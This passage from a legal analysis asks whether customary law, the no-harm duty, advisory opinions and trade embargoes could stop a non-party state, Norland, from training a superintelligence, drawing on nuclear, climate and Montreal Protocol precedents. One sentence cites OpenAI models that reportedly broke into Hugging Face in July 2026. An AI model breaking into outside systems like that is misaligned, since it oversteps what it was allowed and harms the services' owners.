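Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana took a different view in a 1996 dissent about nuclear weapons. He argued that a weapon that could annihilate mankind affects every state equally, because the test is who would suffer from its use, not who owns it. Supporters of a ban could say the same of superintelligence. His reasoning would give Fiji's opinion as much weight as America's, which would help a coalition that had to start without the superpowers. But no majority of the court has adopted it, and it would not remove the other obstacle, since state practice would still not be uniform if the United States and China kept building superintelligence.

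In the Norland example both governments have joined the treaty, so this difficulty shrinks. In reality neither has accepted a ban.

### Nuclear weapons as a test

Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, because many governments have tried for decades to show that customary law forbids a technology that could destroy civilisation. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court answered in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion by fourteen judges.

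| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| No rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| No rule comprehensively and universally prohibits it | 11 to 3 |
| It would generally breach the law of armed conflict, but the court cannot decide about extreme self-defence, where a state's survival is at stake | 7 to 7, with the president's casting vote |
| States must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring the talks to a conclusion | Unanimous |

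Opponents of nuclear weapons argued that a customary ban existed because no state had used them in war in the fifty years since 1945. The nuclear powers replied that they had always reserved the right to use them in self-defence, and that circumstances justifying their use had never arisen. The International Court of Justice found states "profoundly divided" over what the restraint meant, so it could not conclude that they believed themselves legally bound.

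The opponents also relied on a long series of General Assembly resolutions, starting in 1961, that declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal. Several had passed with many votes against and abstentions. The judges accepted that such resolutions can be evidence of custom, but thought these did not establish a customary ban. They also noted that the Assembly had reached its 1961 conclusion by applying general rules to nuclear weapons, which would have been unnecessary if a specific ban had already existed.

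The case for a customary ban on superintelligence is weaker than the case for one on using nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers at least had usable weapons and refrained from firing them, whereas companies in several countries are working towards superintelligence with their governments' knowledge. The third finding suggests that the coalition would do better to apply an established general duty to the new technology.

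Campaigners later obtained the nuclear ban they wanted as a treaty. In July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention, according to the American Society of International Law's *United Nations Conference Adopts Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). The treaty forbids its parties to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. By 30 November 2026 it had 75 parties and a further 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). The parties are 38 percent of the 197 states counted in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). They are also fewer than the 122 states that voted for the text, so governments evidently find it easier to vote for a treaty than to join it.

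None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the nuclear weapons ban, and neither have the 33 "umbrella" states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. The parties closed their first review conference on 4 December 2026 by adopting a declaration by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). But agreement among the parties is not evidence of what other states accept.

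The nuclear powers have denied that the treaty has any effect on customary law. On the day it was adopted, the United States, Britain and France announced that they would never join it. The UK government also refused to accept "any argument" that the treaty could develop customary law binding on Britain or other non-parties. China and Russia joined the other three in a similar statement in October 2018, and India and Pakistan have made their own. Because so many of the states most affected have objected, a customary ban has probably not formed for any state.

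### Whether danger can speed up custom

Bin Cheng, a specialist in air and space law, introduced the idea of "instant" custom in 1965. The General Assembly had passed resolutions in 1961 and 1963, without opposition, declaring that no state could claim the Moon or other celestial bodies. Only two countries could launch satellites at the time, so there was little state practice. Cheng argued that custom has one essential element, *opinio juris*, and that practice is only evidence of it. On this view, a rule binds states as soon as they all agree that it does.

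The International Law Commission rejects this, saying that some time must pass and that "there is no such thing as 'instant custom'". It sets no minimum period, however, and custom has sometimes formed quickly. In September 1945 President Truman claimed the resources of the continental shelf off the American coast, and by 1958 governments regarded a coastal state's right to its shelf as established or emerging law. But that rule gave every coastal state something valuable, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require the states best able to build it to give something up.

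A lawyer for the coalition might still argue that a ban can become custom quickly. Custom normally develops as some states act, others protest, and a rule emerges from their disputes. But if one finished project could kill everybody, a law that had to wait for violations and protests might come too late. The amount of practice needed depends on the context, according to the commentary on the 2018 conclusions, and few states can attempt superintelligence at all. The lawyer could therefore argue that clear statements from nearly every government, followed by a short period of deliberate restraint, ought to be enough. Michael Scharf, an American law professor, has similarly argued that custom can form from less practice in periods of fundamental change, which he calls "Grotian moments".

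The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion is a serious obstacle to this argument. The court described nuclear weapons as able to "destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet", but still applied the ordinary test for customary law. Governments also disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is, and a government that thinks the risk is tiny has not accepted a duty just because others think the risk is large. Urgency is a good reason to make a rule quickly, but the Charter gives that task to the Security Council. A state could also use the same shortcut just as easily to claim that custom had suddenly come to permit the bombing of data centres.

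These replies seem decisive to us when states have not agreed that the law forbids superintelligence. If nearly all states had said that it does, including those with leading laboratories, a court might reasonably accept a year or two of restraint, though it would normally want more.

### What governments have accepted about AI

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI in March 2024, without a vote. The United States proposed it and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. It promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for development and leaves out military uses. Its strictest passage calls on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, also without a vote, on helping developing countries build their AI capabilities. In August 2025 it set up the scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs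 and a regular dialogue on governance. None of these texts declares any kind of AI research illegal. Norland could quote the Chinese resolution in its defence, since it encourages countries to acquire AI.

The Russian draft of November 2026 is no better as evidence. It does not propose a ban, and resolutions that many states vote against rarely reflect custom.

An earlier General Assembly vote against a line of research did not stop a state that objected. In March 2005 the Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, for a declaration calling on states to prohibit human cloning that was incompatible with human dignity. Britain, which allowed scientists to clone embryos for medical research, replied that the declaration did not bind it and continued to allow the research.

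Summit declarations are closer in subject but legally weaker. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm and agreed to study the risks together. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. In September 2026, 22 governments went further than the earlier declarations by declaring that humans must keep control of AI. But a government could hold that view and still think it lawful to build a superintelligence that humans control.

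National laws mostly count against a customary ban. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess the dangers and report serious incidents. Norland's run would use five times as many operations as that threshold, but a company could lawfully carry it out in France if it met these duties. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies only above 10^26 operations, so it would not cover the run. Such laws are evidence that governments consider large training runs a legitimate business that needs supervision. The American and British bills to ban superintelligence would count as state practice if they passed, but they would show *opinio juris* only if legislators also said that international law required the ban.

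The growing consensus that supporters of a prohibition sometimes cite is about safety. A government that votes for trustworthy AI has accepted that somebody will build it. The coalition should count a statement towards a customary ban only if it declares that building superintelligence is *unlawful*, and so far hardly any government has made such a statement.

### A record that would support the claim

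The evidence for a customary ban is stronger for chemical weapons. States banned their use in war in a 1925 protocol, and nearly every state has joined the 1993 convention that also bans making and possessing them. In March 1988 Iraqi forces gassed Kurdish civilians at Halabja, inside Iraq. Western governments condemned Iraq's use of gas as a breach of international law. Iraq denied the charge and said it respected the rules, rather than claiming a right to use gas on its own territory. The judges in *Tadić* relied on these reactions to find that the ban also covered civil wars. That finding came seventy years after the protocol, and the rule concerned use, which is easier to condemn than research.

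A comparable record for superintelligence would include most of the following:

- a General Assembly resolution declaring that existing law forbids its development, with no votes against from the states that have advanced chips or leading laboratories
- explanations of vote in which those states describe the ban as law, since many governments support resolutions for political reasons
- national bans whose official explanations refer to an international duty
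- governments outside the treaty that cancel projects they could have finished, and say that the law obliged them to
- protests that call an outsider's project illegal, including protests against allies
- accused governments that deny the project or plead an exception, and do not claim a right to continue

Evidence of cancelled projects would be the most persuasive, because a state that acts against its own interests probably believes it has to, but it would also be the hardest to obtain. A coalition that wanted a customary rule could not assemble the record during a 72-day run, so it should start collecting its evidence when the treaty opens for signature and use the word "unlawful" in its protests from the beginning.

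### How Norland can object

Norland can become a persistent objector without waiting to see whether such a record builds up, but it stays exempt from any resulting rule only as long as it keeps up the objection. Under the International Law Commission's conditions, a state must object before the rule exists, express the objection clearly and communicate it to other states, and it has the burden of proving that it did so.

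A short note to the UN Secretary-General, with a request to circulate it to all members, would meet the first conditions:

> Norland does not accept that customary international law prohibits or limits the development of AI systems because of their capabilities or the computing power they require. If such a rule is forming, Norland objects to it, and the rule will not bind Norland. Norland's silence on a later occasion does not withdraw this objection.

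The conditional wording in the second sentence avoids conceding that any rule is forming. Norland should send the note before the treaty conference ends and repeat the objection when the General Assembly votes on a ban, when the treaty enters into force and whenever another state protests against Norland's training run. It does not have to answer every speech, but its conduct has to be consistent, so it should not vote for a resolution declaring superintelligence illegal or accuse a neighbour of breaking international law by training a large model.

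Norland would also do well to find other states that object. If enough do, particularly states with advanced chips, the rule does not form and no state needs an exemption.

Scholars disagree about how solid the persistent objector rule is. The classic authority is a 1951 fisheries case, in which the ICJ remarked that a supposed ten-mile limit on closing off bays could not apply to Norway, because Norway had always opposed it. But the judges had already found that no such general rule existed, so their decision did not depend on this remark. Jonathan Charney, an American scholar, argued in 1985 that objectors seldom hold out once a rule is firmly established. The history of the territorial sea supports his view, since Britain and the United States opposed a twelve-mile limit for years, then adopted it in 1987 and 1988. Critics also find it odd that a state can exempt itself from law that binds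 everyone else. The 2018 conclusions nevertheless treat the persistent objector rule as widely accepted, and Norland could expect most courts to apply it.

Even a perfect objection would exempt Norland only from a new customary rule. Norland would still have to obey a Security Council order, and it would be too late to object to older customary duties, such as the duty to prevent harm to other states.

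### Whether the ban could be a peremptory norm

The coalition could defeat a valid objection by showing that the ban is a peremptory norm, from which no state can exempt itself. For example, South Africa defended apartheid for decades, but its objections gave it no legal right to continue.

The standard for such norms is higher than for ordinary custom. Under conclusions that the International Law Commission adopted in 2022, states must accept both that the rule is law and that no departure from it is allowed. A very large and representative majority of states must take this view, though not every state. The coalition would therefore have to show first that the ban is customary law, and then that states accept that no departure from it is allowed. The second step would be very difficult if the treaty let its Executive Council raise the ceiling or its technical body license exceptions.

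The Commission attached a non-exhaustive list of eight examples, none of which forbids a technology as such. They are the bans on aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture, together with the basic rules of humanitarian law and the right of self-determination.

Supporters of the ban might argue that the ban on genocide covers superintelligence, since it could kill entire peoples. This is difficult to argue because the judges said in the 1996 opinion that the ban on genocide would cover nuclear weapons only where the user intended to destroy a group as such, and a developer who recklessly risks everyone's life does not have that intent. The ban on aggression is more likely to matter in practice, and it would protect Norland if a coalition member bombed the data centre without a lawful ground.

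## Using the existing duty not to harm other states

Under the no-harm rule, also called the duty to prevent harm, Norland already has a customary duty to take care that activities on its territory do not significantly harm other states. The rule is too old for Norland to escape as a persistent objector, and the coalition can invoke it without a treaty signature or a Security Council vote. No other existing rule comes as close to covering the training run. But the no-harm rule would probably require Norland to assess, disclose and regulate the run, not abandon it.

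### How the duty developed

In the 1920s and 1930s a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur fumes into Washington State, where they damaged crops and timber. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. In March 1941 the *Trail Smelter* tribunal ruled that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another, provided the injury is serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of it. The arbitrators awarded damages and let the smelter stay open, but limited its emissions according to the season and the weather.

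*Corfu Channel* (1949) concerned naval mines rather than pollution. Two British destroyers struck them in Albanian waters in October 1946, and 44 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the ICJ inferred that Albania must have known of them, because it kept a close watch on the strait. The judges held that Albania should have warned shipping, since no state may "allow knowingly" the use of its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights.

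The coalition could rely on *Corfu Channel* to ask for similar inferences about Norland, which controls all the evidence at its data centre. It should also send Norland a note describing the danger, so that Norland cannot claim it did not know. But the court also ruled against Britain, for sweeping the channel for mines to collect evidence without Albania's consent.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river between them. The ICJ found that Uruguay had broken a treaty by approving the mills before informing the joint river commission. But the judges refused to make Uruguay prove the mill was safe, and Argentina failed to prove harmful pollution. The one mill that Uruguay had allowed to open kept running. The judges also said general international law may now require a state to assess an industrial project that could seriously harm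 a neighbour.

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) turned these principles into a procedure. Article 2 defines risk by both probability and severity, so it covers a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The harm can be to people, property or the environment. Most people who fear superintelligence fear disastrous harm, even if they disagree about its probability. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, used a similar definition for environmental risks to areas that no state controls.

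The 2001 articles are not a treaty, so Norland is bound only by the parts that reflect custom, such as the basic duty of care. Pemmaraju (2023), who oversaw the Commission's work on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly took note of the articles, but governments have not turned them into a convention.

### The climate opinion of July 2025

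The ICJ discussed the duty most fully in its advisory opinion on climate change, which the General Assembly requested at Vanuatu's initiative. The opinion helps the coalition mainly through its passages on states outside the climate treaties (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025).

The judges rejected some governments' argument that those treaties displaced the general duty. They held that customary obligations "are the same for all States", whether or not a state has joined the treaties. A non-party that cooperates with the members as fully as a member would may be meeting its customary duties. If it does not, it has "the full burden" of showing that its policies comply. The rule for non-parties matters in practice because the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

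If the same reasoning applied to AI, Norland could stay outside the prohibition treaty but would have to show that it was taking adequate care by other means. The judges also said that treaties and even non-binding standards can help define adequate care, so the coalition could cite its ceiling of 10^24 operations as evidence of what a careful government does. That argument would be much weaker for a treaty with 40 members than for the climate treaties, which nearly every state has joined at some point.

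The duty is one of conduct, so a state that takes proper care does not breach it merely because harm occurs. The required care rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm, and with the state's wealth and expertise. For climate change, the judges called the standard "stringent". They added that a state breaches the duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even where the science is uncertain.

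Two further findings would help against Norland. A government can be responsible for failing to regulate a dangerous activity even when a private company carries it out. That failure can also be unlawful before anyone has suffered a loss, although an injured state claiming compensation must show what caused its losses.

On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly endorsed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change* (2026) lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. The resolution is not binding, but Northeastern University's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) treats it as an affirmation of what states believe the law requires, which makes it useful evidence of customary law. The resolution's sponsors had toned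 it down under pressure from large emitters, according to The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026). Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) ("Obliged to act") reported that the United States had pressed Vanuatu to withdraw the resolution.

This is awkward for an American-led coalition. Norland would ask why Washington was applying to Norland's computers an approach it had refused to endorse for its own emissions. The inconsistency would not release Norland from the duty, but the coalition could lose support because of it.

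### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

Climate change is the strongest available comparison because, like AI, it threatens every state and comes largely from private companies. AI is the easier case in one respect, because Norland's run takes place at a single site under one government, while greenhouse gases come from billions of sources.

The first difficulty is that superintelligence has no scientific record comparable to the one on climate change. The judges set a stringent standard because they considered the risk to the climate "indisputably established", based on decades of reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could eventually provide part of such a record, but only if its members agree.

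The second is measurement. Governments report their emissions, each extra tonne adds to the warming, and scientists can estimate every country's share. Inspectors could count Norland's 5×10^25 operations just as exactly, but they could infer little about the danger from the total, because dozens of commercial models of similar size have not caused a catastrophe. Causation would also be hard to prove after an accident. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, finds that opaque AI systems complicate that proof. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers the law on compensation for cross-border AI harm underdeveloped. Compensation would be useless after human extinction, so the coalition has to rely on prevention.

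The climate opinion was also about the environment, and Norland would argue that its reasoning applies only there. *Corfu Channel* is a good answer because it concerned mines, not pollution. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2023) likewise applies states' duties of diligence to AI technologies. The 2001 articles help less than their definition of risk suggests, since they cover only activities that threaten harm "through their physical consequences". A chemical leak plainly qualifies. A training run sends nothing dangerous across the border by itself, although the finished system might later disable a power grid or help someone make a pathogen. It is unsettled whether such harm would be a physical consequence of the run.

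### Whether a disputed catastrophe is enough

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make the fullest argument that existing law covers extinction risk. They start from the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible damage. They regard it as a general principle that extends to AI, because governments first applied it to the environment and later to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. They also rely on the right to life, which requires states to guard against reasonably foreseeable threats, including threats to people abroad. They conclude that governments must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

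Their evidence of the risk includes a 2022 survey in which over a third of language-technology researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. The survey did not ask how likely this was, which limits what it proves, though the legal test also refers to plausible indications.

Druzin and colleagues report the opposing authorities fairly. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges said that the precautionary principle had yet to receive "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that general international law applies the principle only to the environment. John McGinnis, an American law professor, objects that AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about existential risk, so regulating that risk should wait. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of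 precaution who accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. But Sunstein was advising regulators on good policy, and his argument does not establish that international law obliges Norland to follow that advice.

A German case gives a better idea of how judges might react. A woman asked the courts to make Germany act against the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because she feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected her complaint in February 2010. It held that she had to give a coherent account of how the experiment could cause the disaster, however large the disaster was, because otherwise anyone could block any research by imagining a large enough catastrophe.

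The coalition has more evidence than the collider's critics did. Many leading AI researchers share its concern, and it can cite the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. This is probably enough to require Norland to investigate, because ignoring plausible warnings is itself a failure of care. But before requiring Norland to stop, a court would probably want evidence about this particular run, such as test results from the developer's earlier models.

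### What care would require of Norland

The standard of care can be uncertain in practice, as McIntyre, in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle*, observes. The 2001 articles give the best guide to what it would involve:

- **Assessment.** Norland would study before training what the system might do, how it could fail and whom it could harm abroad.
- **Regulation.** It would require a licence, inspect the developer and enforce the conditions.
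- **Notice.** It would send its findings to the states at risk and allow them up to six months to respond before authorising the run.
- **Consultation.** It would negotiate in good faith over safeguards.
- **Suspension.** If Norland gave no notice, an affected state could demand consultations and ask it to pause the activity for a reasonable period, where appropriate.

The six-month wait would help the coalition a great deal, since it is two and a half times as long as the run, but it is one of the provisions least likely to be customary law. The climate opinion recognised duties to notify and consult in some circumstances but set no period. The articles would also let Norland withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, which could include most of what an inspector would want to see.

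None of this amounts to a ban. The articles deal only with activities that international law does not prohibit. If consultations fail, the state may go ahead as long as it takes the others' interests into account. An international tribunal took a similar approach in 2001, when Ireland tried to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The tribunal refused to suspend the plant's authorisation and ordered the two governments to exchange information and devise ways to prevent pollution.

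Supporters of a ban have one serious reply. A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent disaster, and many supporters believe no known safeguard would control a superintelligence. If they are right, the only appropriate measure is not to build one. The logic is sound, but a court would have to accept both that the run could produce a superintelligence and that no safeguard would work, and Norland's experts would dispute both claims.

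### Who could complain, and to which court

A state can normally complain of a breach only if the breach injured it. Article 48 of the Commission's separate articles on state responsibility, also from 2001, makes an exception by allowing any state to object if the duty is owed to the international community as a whole. Lawyers call such duties *erga omnes*, Latin for "towards all".

The judges placed the duty to protect the climate in this category because all states share an interest in the atmosphere and the high seas. An interest in human survival seems at least as widely shared, but no court has extended the category to AI. If one did, Fiji could demand that Norland end its breach, promise not to repeat it and compensate any victims, but Fiji could not claim compensation for itself. Ending the breach might mean pausing the run until Norland had completed a proper assessment. A breach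 could also allow some countermeasures.

But a state with a right to complain still needs the other state's consent to a court's jurisdiction. In 1995 the ICJ declined to decide Portugal's case against Australia over a treaty with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor. The judges agreed that every state must respect the East Timorese people's right to self-determination, but they could not rule on the conduct of Indonesia, which had not accepted their jurisdiction. Norland could consent through a general declaration, a clause in a treaty it had joined or an agreement for the particular case. The Gambia could sue Myanmar over the treatment of the Rohingya because both belonged to the Genocide Convention, which gives the ICJ jurisdiction over disputes. No AI treaty gives the court similar jurisdiction over Norland.

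In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to pursue disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction, and in 2016 the judges dismissed those three cases because no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. The coalition should therefore send Norland written objections early, in case Norland has accepted the court's jurisdiction.

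Druzin and colleagues suggest human rights bodies as an alternative, since many can already hear complaints. That might work for Norland's own citizens, but foreigners would have a harder time, at least in Europe. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a climate claim by six young Portuguese people against more than 30 governments other than Portugal's, because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction.

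### Asking the court for advice

The General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on any legal question without Norland's consent. In practice, a simple majority of members voting yes or no has been enough. The Assembly asked its 1994 question about nuclear weapons by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, just short of two-thirds of the yes and no votes. It requested the climate opinion by consensus, according to Climate Case Chart's *Request for an advisory opinion on the obligations of States*. No government has a veto, so a coalition that had to start without the superpowers could still use this route.

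The question might read:

> What are the obligations of states under international law, including the duty to prevent significant harm to other states, with respect to AI systems under development within their jurisdiction that may cause catastrophic harm?

The question is deliberately worded without Norland's name. In 1923 the ICJ's predecessor declined to advise on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia, partly because Russia was outside the League of Nations and refused to take part. Norland is a UN member, and the ICJ has rejected similar objections from members, but a general question gives Norland less to object to. The ICJ will refuse a proper request only for "compelling reasons", and it had never refused one when the Center for Progressive Reform's *The General Assembly's Request for an Advisory Opinion from the ICJ* discussed the climate case.

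The length of the wait depends mostly on how urgent and how broad the question is.

| Subject | Request | Opinion | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to arbitrate over the Palestinian mission in New York | March 1988 | April 1988 | 55 |
| Israel's wall in occupied Palestinian territory | December 2003 | July 2004 | 214 |
| Nuclear weapons | December 1994 | July 1996 | 571 |
| Climate change | March 2023 | July 2025 | 847 |

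Only the 1988 opinion would have arrived within Norland's 72 days, and it addressed a narrow question about one agreement. A question about AI would require evidence on the risk and statements from dozens of governments, so the Assembly would have to request an opinion long before any particular run began.

An opinion could settle whether the duty extends beyond the environment, what kind of evidence triggers it and whether every state may complain of a breach, though it would not bind Norland or stop its computers. National judges might then rely on the opinion, as Dutch judges relied on the climate opinion in finding that the Netherlands was doing too little to protect the residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. Governments sometimes respond too. In 2019 the court advised Britain to give up the Chagos Islands, and in 2025 Britain signed a treaty to transfer sovereignty over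 them to Mauritius.

The judges might also give an answer that helps Norland. If they found the danger too speculative to require more than an assessment, Norland could publish one, quote the opinion and continue training.

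## Refusing to trade with a non-party

A coalition member can refuse to sell Norland AI chips without showing that the training run is illegal, unless it has promised Norland the trade it is refusing. Norland has such promises because it belongs to the WTO. The legality of an embargo therefore depends mostly on older treaties between Norland and the coalition's members, and hardly at all on the treaty Norland declined to join.

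### How to classify a measure

A government can test any proposed measure in this order:

1. Does the measure break a duty owed to Norland? If not, it is retorsion and needs no excuse.
2. If it does, is there an exception in the treaty that creates the duty?
3. If there is none, does the measure meet the conditions for a countermeasure, including an earlier breach by Norland?

A measure that fails all three tests is unlawful. The International Law Commission's commentary on its 2001 articles on state responsibility, collected with later rulings in *Countermeasures*, lists embargoes, limits on diplomatic contact and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples of retorsion. The motive is irrelevant, so a government may end aid to Norland simply because it resents Norland's refusal to sign. The word "sanction" has no precise legal meaning, so calling a measure a sanction doesn't help to classify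 it.

| Measure against Norland | Duty it may break | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing visas or recalling an ambassador | Normally none | Retorsion |
| Ending voluntary aid | None, unless a treaty promised it | Retorsion |
| Refusing to sell chips | WTO rules on exports | Needs a WTO exception |
| Stopping flights without the notice an air treaty requires | The air treaty | Lawful only as a countermeasure |
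| Freezing the central bank's reserves | Probably state immunity | Lawful only as a countermeasure |
| Searching Norland's embassy | Diplomatic inviolability | Unlawful even as a countermeasure |

### Nicaragua and economic pressure

In the 1980s the United States armed rebels against Nicaragua's government. It also stopped aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut its quota for sugar imports from Nicaragua by 90 percent in 1983 and banned all trade with the country on 1 May 1985. Nicaragua argued that these economic measures together broke the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs.

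The International Court of Justice rejected that argument in its *Military and Paramilitary Activities* judgment of June 1986. It held that supporting the rebels was unlawful intervention, but the economic measures were not. It said a state need not continue trading "longer than it sees fit to do so" unless a treaty or some other specific duty requires it.

The United States did have a treaty obligation to trade with Nicaragua. Their 1956 friendship treaty guaranteed freedom of commerce, and either country could end the treaty only with a year's notice. The United States gave notice on the day it imposed the embargo. The International Court of Justice held, by 12 votes to 3, that the embargo broke the treaty. The treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, but the judges found that the embargo was not necessary. They did not object to the United States ending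 aid, which was voluntary, and they thought the cut to Nicaragua's sugar quota was too limited to defeat the treaty's purpose.

Coalition members should search for old commercial treaties with Norland well before they impose an embargo, because a year's notice of termination is five times as long as the planned run.

Many governments think severe economic coercion is unlawful even when no treaty forbids it. They rely on a declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in 1970, which says that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights. The Assembly has also voted almost every year since 1992 to call for an end to the American embargo on Cuba, including by 165 votes to 7 in October 2025. China, which would help lead the coalition, has long condemned unilateral sanctions, and Norland would quote those statements.

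The 1986 judgment leaves some room for this view. The court defined unlawful intervention as coercion over matters that a state may decide freely, which plainly include whether to join a treaty. It also rejected Nicaragua's economic complaint in a single sentence about the measures before it, which left open whether harsher ones might be unlawful. But those measures included a complete trade ban by Nicaragua's most powerful neighbour. If that was not unlawful intervention, a refusal to sell one type of product is very unlikely to be. Norland would have a better argument if the coalition cut off its food, medicine and fuel until Norland signed.

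### Treaties that cut off outsiders

Treaties often require their members to restrict trade with non-parties. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023), on the proposed plastics treaty, describes such restrictions as one of the two most common kinds of clause on non-parties, along with clauses under which members encourage non-parties to join.

The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, required members to stop importing the main chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Later bans covered products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Members also had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, and could not subsidise such exports.

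Under an exception in paragraph 8, members may trade with a non-party if they determine that it fully complies with the controls and has supplied data to prove it. A state that declines to sign can therefore avoid the penalty, which falls on states that keep using the chemicals.

South Korea is the best evidence that the restrictions encouraged governments to join. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), Korean factories raised their output of the chemicals from 36 percent of national consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and could probably have met all of the country's needs. But Korea also exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the protocol threatened its access to the American and European markets. Korea joined in 1992 and then had to apply the same rules to others. UNEP's *Decision XXII/16* found it in breach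 for exporting 55 tonnes of chemicals in 2008 and 2009 to a state that had not accepted an amendment covering them.

India and China responded more to money. They would join only if they got adequate financial help, and few developing countries apart from Mexico joined until the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund. The OECD concluded that nobody could separate the effects of the fund from those of the trade restrictions. It thought the fund brought in the largest countries, and the shrinking market outside the protocol then gave almost every other country a reason to join.

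The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals by danger. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, explain that members may not send non-parties chemicals from the most dangerous group, which includes sarin, or trade with them in the second group, which has some commercial uses. The ban on trade in the second group took effect in April 2000, three years after the convention did. Members may sell non-parties common industrial chemicals in the third group if the buyer's government certifies who will use them and for what. Rautenbach and Kumar, who work for the organisation that runs the convention, write that these measures helped promote universal membership, but they offer no evidence of how many of the 193 parties joined for that reason. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are still not parties.

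Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members send nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without recognised nuclear weapons only if international inspectors can monitor the material. In 1992 the main exporters agreed on a stricter policy that required inspections of all the buyer's nuclear activities. They exempted India in September 2008, at the United States' urging, although India was still outside the treaty. Norland might hope that a powerful friend would one day arrange a similar exemption for its chips.

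The MIRI draft is stricter than the Montreal Protocol in that its presumption of denial applies to every non-party, with no equivalent of paragraph 8. If Norland cancelled its run, kept every later run below the ceiling and published its records, the presumption would still apply. The draft does not treat members equally either. A member's order for chips carries a presumption of approval, but an order for chip-making equipment needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could refuse an ally.

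The draft requires authorisation for other "advanced" chips, defined as any made on a 28-nanometre process or better. Manufacturers have used that process since about 2011, so the rule covers processors in ordinary phones and network equipment. MIRI would also ban imports of outsiders' AI services and restrict the raw materials outsiders need to make chips.

The embargo would have little immediate effect on Norland, since losing the 5,000 chips on order would lengthen its run by only two weeks. It would do more to stop later runs, as Norland's chips wore out.

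### Testing a chip embargo under WTO rules

The embargo presumes approval for exports to members of the AI treaty and denial for exports to Norland, which appears to break two rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods. If a member gives one country an advantage on imports or exports, Article I requires it to give all WTO members the same advantage. Article XI forbids most bans and quotas on exports.

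Article XI would still apply if the coalition used a presumption instead of a ban. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled against Japan for restricting exports of cheap semiconductors, although the government had relied largely on monitoring and informal pressure on companies. The panel looked at whether the system restricted exports in practice.

A separate WTO agreement covers services such as rented computing time. It leaves members more freedom because many of its duties apply only to the sectors each government has listed.

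The coalition would therefore need an exception, and would probably start with GATT Article XXI on security. It lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in any of these situations:

- The action relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to trade in arms, or in other goods supplied directly or indirectly to a military establishment.
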